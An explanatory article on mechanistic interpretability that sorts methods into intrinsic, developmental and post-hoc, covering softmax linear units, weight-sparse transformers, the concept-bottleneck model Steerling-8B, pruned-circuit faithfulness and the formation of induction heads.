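# Interpretability methods classified by when they are applied: shaping a model in training, tracking its development, and analysing the finished model

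## What does it mean to classify interpretability methods by when they are applied?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, tested by intervening on those computations. It is part of interpretability research, the wider effort to make machine-learning systems understandable to people. One way to sort its methods is by when they are applied. Intrinsic methods shape a model during design or training so that it is easier to understand. Developmental methods follow a model through training to see how its internal structure forms. Most methods are post-hoc, which means they try to work out what goes on inside a finished model.

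Developers specify how a neural network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Researchers therefore need interpretability methods to find out what a model has learned. Testing its outputs cannot fully show this, because two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, one by a sound rule and the other by a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs.

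### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input.

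The weights start out random. A language model then trains on text: at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and a score, the loss, is high when the token that actually came next had a low probability. Gradient descent works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

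$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the full list of weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Any rules the model learns, such as rules of grammar or punctuation, are there because they lowered the loss, since the procedure itself doesn't specify them.

Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can run it on text and examine its activations exactly as with the final version.

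### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for every token position in the text, and researchers call this the residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as its input, computes something, and adds the result back in. The stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

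The term $h_0$ represents the input tokens, and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's attention and MLP parts. The formula omits a rescaling step called layer normalisation. This additive structure is a large part of why transformers are well suited to analysis, since a researcher can isolate one component's contribution and study its effect.

Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has several in parallel. At every position, a head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and converts the matches into proportions that add up to one. It then blends the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another set of weights and adds it to the stream. If just one earlier position matches strongly, the head in effect copies information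 from that position to the current one.

An MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron) handles each position separately. It expands the stream into a much larger set of neurons, applies the nonlinear function and projects the result back down:

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The "neurons" in a transformer are usually the ones in this expanded layer. Barez and colleagues describe attention, roughly, as routing and combining information, and MLP layers as transforming features and often retrieving facts.

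### Features, circuits and interventions

A feature is a property of the input or context that a network represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket being open. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents only that feature. A neuron for "blue" would have a high activation at the word "blue" and almost none elsewhere, and forcing its activation up or down would push the output towards or away from blue things. More often, a feature seems to correspond to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many activations. If $\phi$ is the direction and $h$ is the vector of activations, the product $\phi^\top h$ approximately measures how strongly the feature is present.

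The field has not settled on a definition of "feature". Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to the concept it stands for. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) instead require that a feature cannot be decomposed into simpler independent factors. A direction in the activations could meet one requirement but not the other.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. For instance, a neuron might respond both to images of cats and to images of cars, so a high activation doesn't show which of the two is in the picture. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping combinations of neurons.

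Bereska and Gavves illustrate superposition with a toy model from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The network compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$, then computes an estimate of the original, $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Its loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

Suppose a network has five features to represent and only two dimensions. It could give two features a dimension each and drop the other three, or it could represent all five as unit vectors in a plane, 72 degrees apart. In the second case each feature leaks into the others, so turning one on with strength 1 gives a reading of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. A bias $b$ of −0.31 cancels the positive leakage, and ReLU removes the negative. All five can then be distinguished as long as only one is on. When several are on,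 the readings start to mix.

Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, and the toy network represents more features as sparsity rises. Larger networks have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, citing a result by Lecomte and colleagues that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own.

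A circuit is a part of the network's computational graph said to carry out a given behaviour. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the paths by which one affects another. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads. Suppose a text contains "Vera Lind" and "Vera" appears again later. A head in an early layer records at the position of "Lind" that the preceding token was "Vera". A head in a later layer matches the new "Vera" against that record and copies "Lind" as the prediction.

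Researchers test claims about what a circuit does by interfering with it. One method is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its activation with a neutral value, such as zero or an average over many inputs. If ablating the later head stops the model from completing "Vera" with "Lind", that is evidence that the head mattered. However, an unnatural activation can also break the behaviour merely by putting the network in a state it never otherwise reaches.

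Activation patching avoids some of this by using an activation from a real run. In an example from Bereska and Gavves, a researcher runs a model on text about the Colosseum in Rome, stores an activation, and inserts it while the model processes text about the Eiffel Tower in Paris. If the prediction switches from "Paris" to "Rome", the inserted activation carried information about the location.

Interventions of this kind distinguish mechanistic work from description. They can show that a model's output depends on a fact represented in its activations, which is a stronger result than showing that the fact can be read from them.

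### One behaviour, three approaches

Closing a quotation is a small example of a language model's behaviour. After processing an opening quotation mark and some words, the model should at some point produce the closing mark. In program code, a string's closing mark must match its opening mark, whether single or double. The model therefore needs some internal record that a quotation is open and of which mark opened it.

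The model could do this with several computations. An attention head could find the opening mark and copy its type forward. A neuron could switch on at the opening mark and off at the closing one. Or the model could rely on cruder cues, such as how long quotations usually run. All of these might score well on ordinary text, but their predictions would differ on a long quotation or on one quotation inside another.

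Intrinsic interpretability means designing or training a model in ways that make it easier to understand. For example, a researcher who wants to understand how a model closes quotations might force most of its weights to be zero throughout training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. If the trained model closes quotations correctly, the path from opening mark to closing mark should then run through few components, and researchers have traced a compact quotation circuit in a sparse model. Restricting the weights makes an explanation easier to find, but someone still has to trace the circuit.

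Developmental interpretability studies how a model's internal structure forms and changes over training. The researcher can leave the training recipe unchanged and collect checkpoints. At each one, she measures how often the model picks the correct closing mark and tests whether a particular head or feature is yet responsible for that choice. She may find that accuracy climbs suddenly at the step where the head begins to copy the mark's type. She may also find an earlier period in which the model closed quotations by length alone. That period might leave no obvious trace in the final weights.

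Post-hoc interpretability is the analysis of a model after it has been trained, and it needs only the finished weights. The researcher compares activations inside and outside quotations, picks out a neuron or direction that differs, and ablates it to see whether closing marks disappear. She can also patch an activation from a string that opened with a double mark into a run where the mark was single, to see which closing mark the model produces. The inspection step predates transformers. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers who examined recurrent networks (an older design that processes text one step at a time) neuron by neuron found neurons that tracked quotes and brackets. Such a neuron is a good candidate for a mechanism, but a correlation with quotation marks alone does not show that the network uses the neuron to close them.

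The classification depends on purpose as well as timing. Intrinsic and developmental work can both happen while a model trains, but an intrinsic method changes the model to make it easier to interpret, while a developmental study examines how the model's structure formed.

### Where the classification comes from

The first and last classes are older than mechanistic interpretability. They come from explainable AI, a field that aims to explain the decisions of machine-learning systems to the people who use them or are affected by them. An influential early version of the division, in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), sorted methods by the question they answer rather than by when they are applied. It distinguished transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives users other information from the model, such as a verbal justification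 or a similar past case, and may leave the mechanism unexplained.

Lipton described several levels of transparency. A person might be able to step through the whole model in reasonable time, understand each part separately, or understand the training algorithm well enough to prove that it converges. He denied that any family of models is inherently transparent, since a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. He also said that his division between transparency and post-hoc interpretability was not absolute. Mechanistic interpretability fits both categories. Most of its methods are post-hoc by timing because they start from a trained model, but they aim to find out how the model works, which is transparency in Lipton's terms.

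Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, recommended building interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. Her interpretable models obey constraints on their form, such as using few variables or never lowering a prediction when a certain input rises. The "explanations" she criticised are second models built to imitate a black box. She argued that such an imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the original completely, nobody would need the original. Even where its outputs match, the imitation may not show how the black box produces them.

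Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and COMPAS appears not to be linear, so the linear model could have relied on race where COMPAS did not. The linear model may therefore lack faithfulness, the match between an explanation and the computation that produces the output.

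Rudin had good evidence that people often do not need a black-box model. COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, requires more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted reoffending equally well. That evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, and nobody has a comparably simple substitute for a language model. Her criticism of explanations that imitate the original model also does not apply directly to ablation and patching, which act on the original network. It applies more to mechanistic tools that train an auxiliary model and then study that model.

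Neural network researchers adopted the word "intrinsic" but gave it a broader meaning. For Rudin, it implied a model whose reasoning a person could follow. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, also counts training a model to be easier to study, which is a much weaker requirement. The survey classifies methods first by which part of the network they explain and only then by timing. Its reason is that how a technique works typically matters more to engineers than when they use it.

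*AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on making AI systems act as people intend, divides interpretability methods primarily by "the stage of intervention". It includes mechanistic work in both of its categories, classing a redesigned activation function that yields more interpretable neurons as intrinsic, and circuit analysis and patching as post-hoc. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) instead classes all mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc.

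Bereska and Gavves added the developmental class to this scheme when they organised their survey by when and how researchers interpret a model in relation to its training. They regarded developmental interpretability as mainly a separate field, though one that often overlaps with mechanistic interpretability. Their main example of overlap is a study by Olsson and colleagues, which linked the formation of induction heads to a distinct phase of training in which models became better at using earlier context. The case for a separate class is based on an analogy with biology, where some features of an organism are easier to explain from its evolutionary history than from its anatomy. Two years later, Barez and colleagues kept the distinction, contrasting research on the learning trajectory with research on a fixed checkpoint.

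However, the third class appears only in that survey of research. When Bereska and Gavves classify individual techniques, they use just two phases, intrinsic and post-hoc. This makes some sense, because a developmental study often applies an existing technique to one checkpoint after another.

The survey is also inconsistent about when intrinsic methods act. Its introduction places these methods before training, its section on intrinsic interpretability describes them as constraining the training process, and a table of techniques lists their phase as "Pre/During". Here, intrinsic interpretability covers methods applied before or during training. Replacing a linear layer with a bilinear one, which is meant to give each neuron a single meaning, is an architectural choice that developers make before the first training step. Brain-inspired modular training adds a penalty based on spatial layout,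 which influences every weight update until training ends.

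## How can a model be trained so that its workings are easier to understand?

Ordinary training does not favour weights or activations that a person can follow, so intrinsic methods add that preference. Softmax linear units change the formula that an MLP layer applies to its neurons, and weight-sparse training removes most of the connections between components. Guide Labs went further with its language model Steerling-8B, training one internal layer to represent thousands of named concepts. These methods all make part of a model easier to read, but that part can give a misleading picture of the rest.

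### Softmax linear units

Let $u = W_1h + b_1$ be the vector of neuron values in an MLP layer before the nonlinear function. For that function many transformers use GeLU, which is close to $u \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7u)$ and treats every neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, which converts all the entries into proportions that add up to one:

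$$\text{SoLU}(u)_i = u_i \cdot \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Each neuron's output now depends on every other neuron in the layer. If four neurons have the values (4, 1, 4, 1), the exponentials are about 54.6 for each 4 and 2.7 for each 1, so each 4 gets a share of 0.476 and each 1 gets 0.024. Multiplying each value by its share gives roughly (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). This increases the ratio of the large values to the small ones from four to about eighty.

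The same arithmetic shrinks features that a network spreads over several neurons. A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while a feature spread evenly as (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. This was meant to encourage the network to give more features their own neurons during training, leaving fewer polysemantic neurons.

Models with softmax linear units alone performed only about as well as standard models 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues found that adding a layer normalisation step straight after the new function restored the lost performance. With that step, models with 1 to 64 layers (the largest had about 50 billion parameters) matched standard models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

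Unfortunately, the normalisation also restores the suppressed features. It subtracts the average of a vector and divides by the standard deviation, so multiplying the vector by a constant doesn't change the result. Suppose a feature is spread over two of four neurons as (1, 1, 0, 0). The softmax linear unit shrinks it to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), and normalisation turns that into (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result it would give for the original vector. The single-neuron feature (4, 0, 0, 0) ends up at about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6). Normalisation gives the two vectors the same length, although the single-neuron vector was about seven times as long before that step.

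When both kinds of feature are present, the single-neuron feature still dominates. The vector (4, 1, 1, 0) also comes out at about (1.7, −0.6, −0.6, −0.6), which leaves the two middle entries almost indistinguishable from the last. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Those in the first line up with neurons and dominate when active, while those in the second have a large effect only when no feature from the first is present. They also pointed out that the denominator of the softmax cancels in the normalisation, so it changes the activations that a researcher looks at but not the model's output.

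To test whether the neurons were easier to understand, some of the authors judged 600 of them, drawn equally from standard and modified models of five sizes, without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 pieces of text that strongly activated it. A neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the pass rate was about 35% for the standard versions and about 60% for the modified ones. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the standard activation function scored about halfway between the standard and modified versions, so the new function may account for only part of the improvement.

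The test also covered only strong activations, where a softmax linear unit would be expected to look clean. One author sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but the authors later became more pessimistic about their main measure because, as the check suggested, a neuron can have one meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active.

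The method did help in practice. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of standard models, but in the modified models they quickly found neurons such as one for the word "die" in German and separate ones for the same word in Dutch and Afrikaans. The experiment also provided circumstantial evidence for superposition, because performance recovered once features spread across neurons could pass through the layer.

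Standard models may already be easier to interpret than this work assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They used the neurons directly to trace circuits. A sparse description can still include polysemantic neurons, but the result weakens the case for redesigning the activation function just to make neurons usable.

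### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which are entries in the stream's list of numbers. Spreading a concept over many channels or neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things.

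After every ordinary training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero:

$$W_{t+1} = \text{TopK}(W_t + \Delta W_t)$$

If a row of four weights is (0.90, −0.05, 0.30, −0.60) and only two can be nonzero, the row becomes (0.90, 0, 0, −0.60). The optimiser still updates the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if its next update makes it one of the two largest in magnitude.

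All weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed to be nonzero usually falls steadily over the first half. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero at the end. This differs from the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token but have almost no zero weights.

Gao and colleagues also limited activations, typically keeping only the largest quarter at each location. This milder limit helped up to a point, beyond which the trade-off between capability and interpretability got worse.

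To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they used a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, channels inside attention heads, and reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are single nonzero weights.

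The algorithm gives every node an on/off switch. Nodes that are off are fixed at their average activation over the training data. The algorithm trains the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of nodes left on. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the correct answer.

The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models with a similar loss on ordinary text from the training distribution. Gao and colleagues also ablated every node outside the circuit, so that only the circuit's nodes could vary. The model could still do the task, which shows that the circuit is sufficient under this kind of ablation. When they instead ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network intact, performance collapsed, which shows that the model depends on those nodes.

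### How a sparse model closes a string

One task was to close a quoted string in Python. In the training data, the opening quotation mark usually comes right after a bracket, as in `print("`, and the tokeniser treats the two as a single token.

The circuit begins in the first MLP layer, where two neurons respond to the opening token. One is a detector, with a positive activation for either kind of mark. The other is a classifier, with a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Both write to the residual stream at that token's position.

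An attention head in a later layer uses the detector's output as a key and the classifier's output as a value. Its query at the final position is a positive constant, so it matches the key at the opening token wherever that token is. If the classifier wrote +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head would copy approximately that number to the final position. There, a positive number raises the score of a closing double mark and a negative number raises the score of a closing single mark.

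The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It finds the opening mark and copies its type, without using the string's length or a neuron that stays active throughout the string.

Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, checking their descriptions of nodes with activation patching. They were confident about the circuit that closes strings on the task's own examples, but on the wider training data only some of its nodes had a single meaning. The circuit's components have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9, so explaining how the model closes strings doesn't explain everything these components do.

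A circuit for closing lists offers better evidence that such explanations are right, because it led to predictions about new inputs. The model must determine whether a list is flat and needs one closing bracket, or nested and needs two. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far. A second head compares this average with a threshold. If the detector outputs 1 for each opening bracket, the average for two brackets is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100.

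If this account is right, the model should treat a very long nested list as flat, and the full, unpruned model did start to fail as lists got longer. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list should make a flat list look nested, and they did make the model close a flat list with two brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests that this failure is not specific to sparse training.

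This circuit was much less isolated than the one for strings. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out further components with another 1,217 edges. They thought the circuit would be hard to trace without examples chosen for the task.

### What sparsity costs

At a fixed total size, sparser weights gave smaller circuits but a worse model. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gave both smaller circuits and a better model. However, Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than current language models have.

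The sparse models built by Gao and colleagues also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that calculations with weights scattered irregularly through a matrix mostly can't run on a chip's fastest units, which are designed for dense blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, those units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion elsewhere on the chip. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that even specialised hardware would need extra space to route each weight separately, so they do not expect models of this kind to match frontier models.

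Leo Gao has since described having to train a new model as a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he explains that weight sparsity is a simple way to be sure that interactions between components are sparse. The team hopes that small sparse models will reveal patterns that also occur in larger dense ones. It has also tried training linear maps between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one.

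### Small circuits can be wrong

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated much of this work on models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. But several other experiments suggested that the pruned circuits did not always match what the full model was computing.

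Drori tested the pruning algorithm on a nonsensical task. After a phrase such as "when Leo ran", the correct next word was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. No model trained on ordinary stories should have a mechanism for this, yet the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, which asks for "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is mildly reassuring that the nonsensical task needed more, but a method that can find a circuit for nonsense could also find one for a real task that the model does in some other way.

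Another experiment used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning examples always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. One full model answered 81% of those cases correctly, so it can't have relied on the second rule alone. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits got almost all the same-gender cases wrong.

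Pruning changed the meaning of some nodes. One was negative on female names in a pruned model and positive on male names in the original. In another circuit, pruning had removed the attention pattern the original model used to find the name, and the circuit instead relied on values that were close to zero everywhere except at names.

A commenter on the post suggested an explanation based on similar experience with other methods. A large network contains many important nodes whose effects could cancel out, so an algorithm that chooses which nodes to ablate may be able to produce almost any result from the few it keeps. The commenter proposed ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, so that the algorithm cannot depend on one convenient combination.

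Normalisation makes the problem worse, much as it did for softmax linear units. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalisation step scales up what remains, so a small contribution towards the correct answer becomes a large one. When Drori froze the scaling at its original values, circuits with the same task loss were much larger. Freezing the scaling improved generalisation in one model but worsened it in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

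These findings count against the pruning algorithm more than against sparse training. Drori also set pruned activations to zero in most experiments, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, which may give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that using averages was an imperfect test and that their circuits fell short of stricter tests. The evidence for their hand-checked string and bracket circuits goes beyond circuit size, because they patched individual nodes and, for brackets, predicted failures in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure is less secure because it comes from automatic pruning across all the tasks.

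### Explaining one weight at a time

In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule could describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model normally sees, rather than on a chosen task.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and proposed up to 100 rules, each written as a small Python function such as "the current token is *import* or *from*". To test a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule held, and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

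$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

$L_0$ is the loss of the original model, $L_\varnothing$ is the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and $L_f$ is the loss with the weight restored only where the rule holds. If these are 2.000, 2.010 and 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. The researchers also restored the weight only where the rule did not hold, which should recover almost none of the effect. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect and its opposite recovered at most 25%. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, because a rule that is always true would recover everything.

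The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights in the MLP layers that passed. In the last column, a weight counts only if its average score over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
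| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and a training corpus. On the strictest measure, the sparse model does about six times as well as the other. The absolute percentages depend heavily on the test. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved them by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

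Looking at weights also showed structure that a label for the whole neuron would leave out. In the model by Gao and colleagues, one neuron that appeared simply to detect numbers had nine nonzero input weights with separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Even in the best case, about 85% of nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some may have a clear role that the rules could not express. The rules mostly depended on the current token and one or two neighbours, and none tracked a condition such as being inside an open string. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stress that a successful rule shows when a weight matters, not what it computes.

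Other intrinsic methods also change the connections. Barez and colleagues list Kolmogorov–Arnold networks alongside weight-sparse training. These networks replace the single number on each connection with a learned curve that a researcher can plot. Brain-inspired modular training adds a spatial penalty that discourages long connections, so related neurons tend to group together.

### Concept bottlenecks and Steerling-8B

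A concept bottleneck fixes the meaning of some internal variables in advance. Koh and colleagues introduced the original design for classifiers in 2020. In this design, the model first predicts a set of human-labelled concepts and then makes its decision from those concepts alone. A bird classifier might estimate "red wings" and "short beak" before it names a species. If the last step is linear, anyone can see how much each concept contributed.

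This is harder for a language model, because no short list of concepts covers everything that people write about. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guide Labs built a list of concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to use it. The researchers work at Guide Labs, which builds such models and so has an interest in showing that they perform well. They argue that people who apply interpretability methods after training are looking for structure that training never required the model to have.

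To build the list, the team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages. A language model tagged each passage with attributes such as topic, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, used a language model to name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left more than 33,000 concepts. The team then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts to passages and used it to label all 1.5 trillion tokens of training data.

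In one test of the library's concepts, human annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept. They judged that the words formed a recognisable idea in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. In a second test, on 34 concepts, annotators rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 for fit and names written by other people 3.50. Both tests assessed only the library, so they do not show what the corresponding variables in the trained model represent.

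### How the concept layer works

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks. One reason for this choice is that researchers can remove part of the input by masking it and measure the effect, without creating an input unlike anything in training.

The concept layer sits between the transformer, or backbone, and the final step that gives every possible token a score. It splits the backbone's output $h$ into three parts:

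$$h = \sum_i k_iK_i + \sum_j u_jU_j + \varepsilon$$

Each $k_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how active a named concept is, and $K_i$ is that concept's direction. The $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for a larger set of concepts that have no names. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. Because the final step is linear, the score for a token $y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i^\top W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j^\top W_y) + \varepsilon^\top W_y$$

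Here $W_y$ is the list of output weights for that token. Suppose the model is scoring the word "goal". The concept "football" has an activation of 0.9 and its direction adds 2.0 to the score at full strength, so it contributes 1.8. "Weather" has an activation of 0.1 and a direction that subtracts 1.0, so it contributes −0.1. If the unnamed concepts contribute 0.8 and the residual 0.3, the score is:

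$$1.8 - 0.1 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.8$$

If a user lowered "football" to 0.2 and changed nothing else, its contribution would fall to 0.4 and the total score to 1.4. These figures are exact, which is the main advantage of this approach over estimating a concept's effect from outside the model.

But the equation would hold even if the concepts were useless and the model relied almost entirely on the residual, because the residual is defined as the difference between $h$ and the other parts. Madsen and colleagues therefore randomly drop parts of the residual during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

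They also train the named concepts to match the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, while the model computes activations for each token, so the training procedure combines the activations at the masked tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three masked tokens, this gives $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.784$. If the passage has the label, training pushes that number towards 1. Another part of the loss trains the unnamed concepts to capture what remains of $h$ after subtracting the correct named concepts.

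### What the results show about cost

Madsen and colleagues tested whether the concept layer reduces performance more as models grow. They trained diffusion models and standard next-token models, with and without the layer, across three orders of magnitude of compute, and compared different model sizes at each compute budget. The layer shifted the fitted scaling exponents by a small amount that was fixed for each design, and they concluded that the performance loss does not grow with scale. In Steerling-8B, the layer accounts for about 4% of the parameters.

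They also found that interpretability improved with compute. Larger runs predicted the labels more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, and routed more of each prediction through concepts instead of the residual. The concepts' directions also matched their names more closely. In contrast, the benefit of softmax linear units shrank in the largest model, although the two studies measured different things.

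The team trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens and then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics. Its average benchmark performance was within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Its capability is far better than weight-sparse training has achieved, and it is a size people actually use. Because the open models also differed in their data and training methods, the scaling experiments are better evidence of how much the concept layer reduces capability. They directly compared models with and without the layer.

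### Concept leakage

A variable trained to represent a concept can also carry other information, a problem called concept leakage. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a variable labelled "sports" also encodes gender. Suppose it tends to be more active in articles about men's teams, and its direction raises the score of the word "his". Splitting the score by concept would correctly show that "sports" contributed to "his", but readers would get the wrong explanation because the label does not mention gender. Turning the concept down to avoid the topic of sport might also change the pronouns.

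We can't detect this from the arithmetic, since the variable contributes the same number whatever it means. Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by training the activations to match the concept labels, but the labels are imperfect. When a language model rated the labels the annotator assigned to new passages, their average relevance was 2.94 out of 5. More accurate labels would not rule out leakage either, because activations of 0.7 and 0.9 can both count as "present" while the difference between them carries other information.

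The concept layer also does not show how the backbone computed an activation of 0.9 for "football". Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to explain every neuron or attention head. The backbone is still a transformer with billions of dense weights, and researchers have to analyse it with other methods to find out why a concept became active.

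## How do researchers follow a model's internal structure as it trains?

A model's internal structure can change a great deal during training while its outputs stay almost the same. Two early studies showed how to measure this from checkpoints, one in language models and the other in a small network that learned arithmetic.

### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 transformers over the course of training to explain in-context learning, which they defined as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured it by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), so the extra 450 tokens hardly helped. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it grew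 to about 0.4 nats, meaning the typical probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. It then stayed at about that level for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes.

Induction heads, which complete a second "Vera" with "Lind", formed in the same window. To find them, Olsson and colleagues gave each model a sequence of random tokens, repeated it, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current token's first appearance. Because the tokens were random, the models couldn't rely on memorised phrases. In large models the window came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training and appeared as a small bump in the loss curve. It didn't coincide with any scheduled change to the learning rate or other settings.

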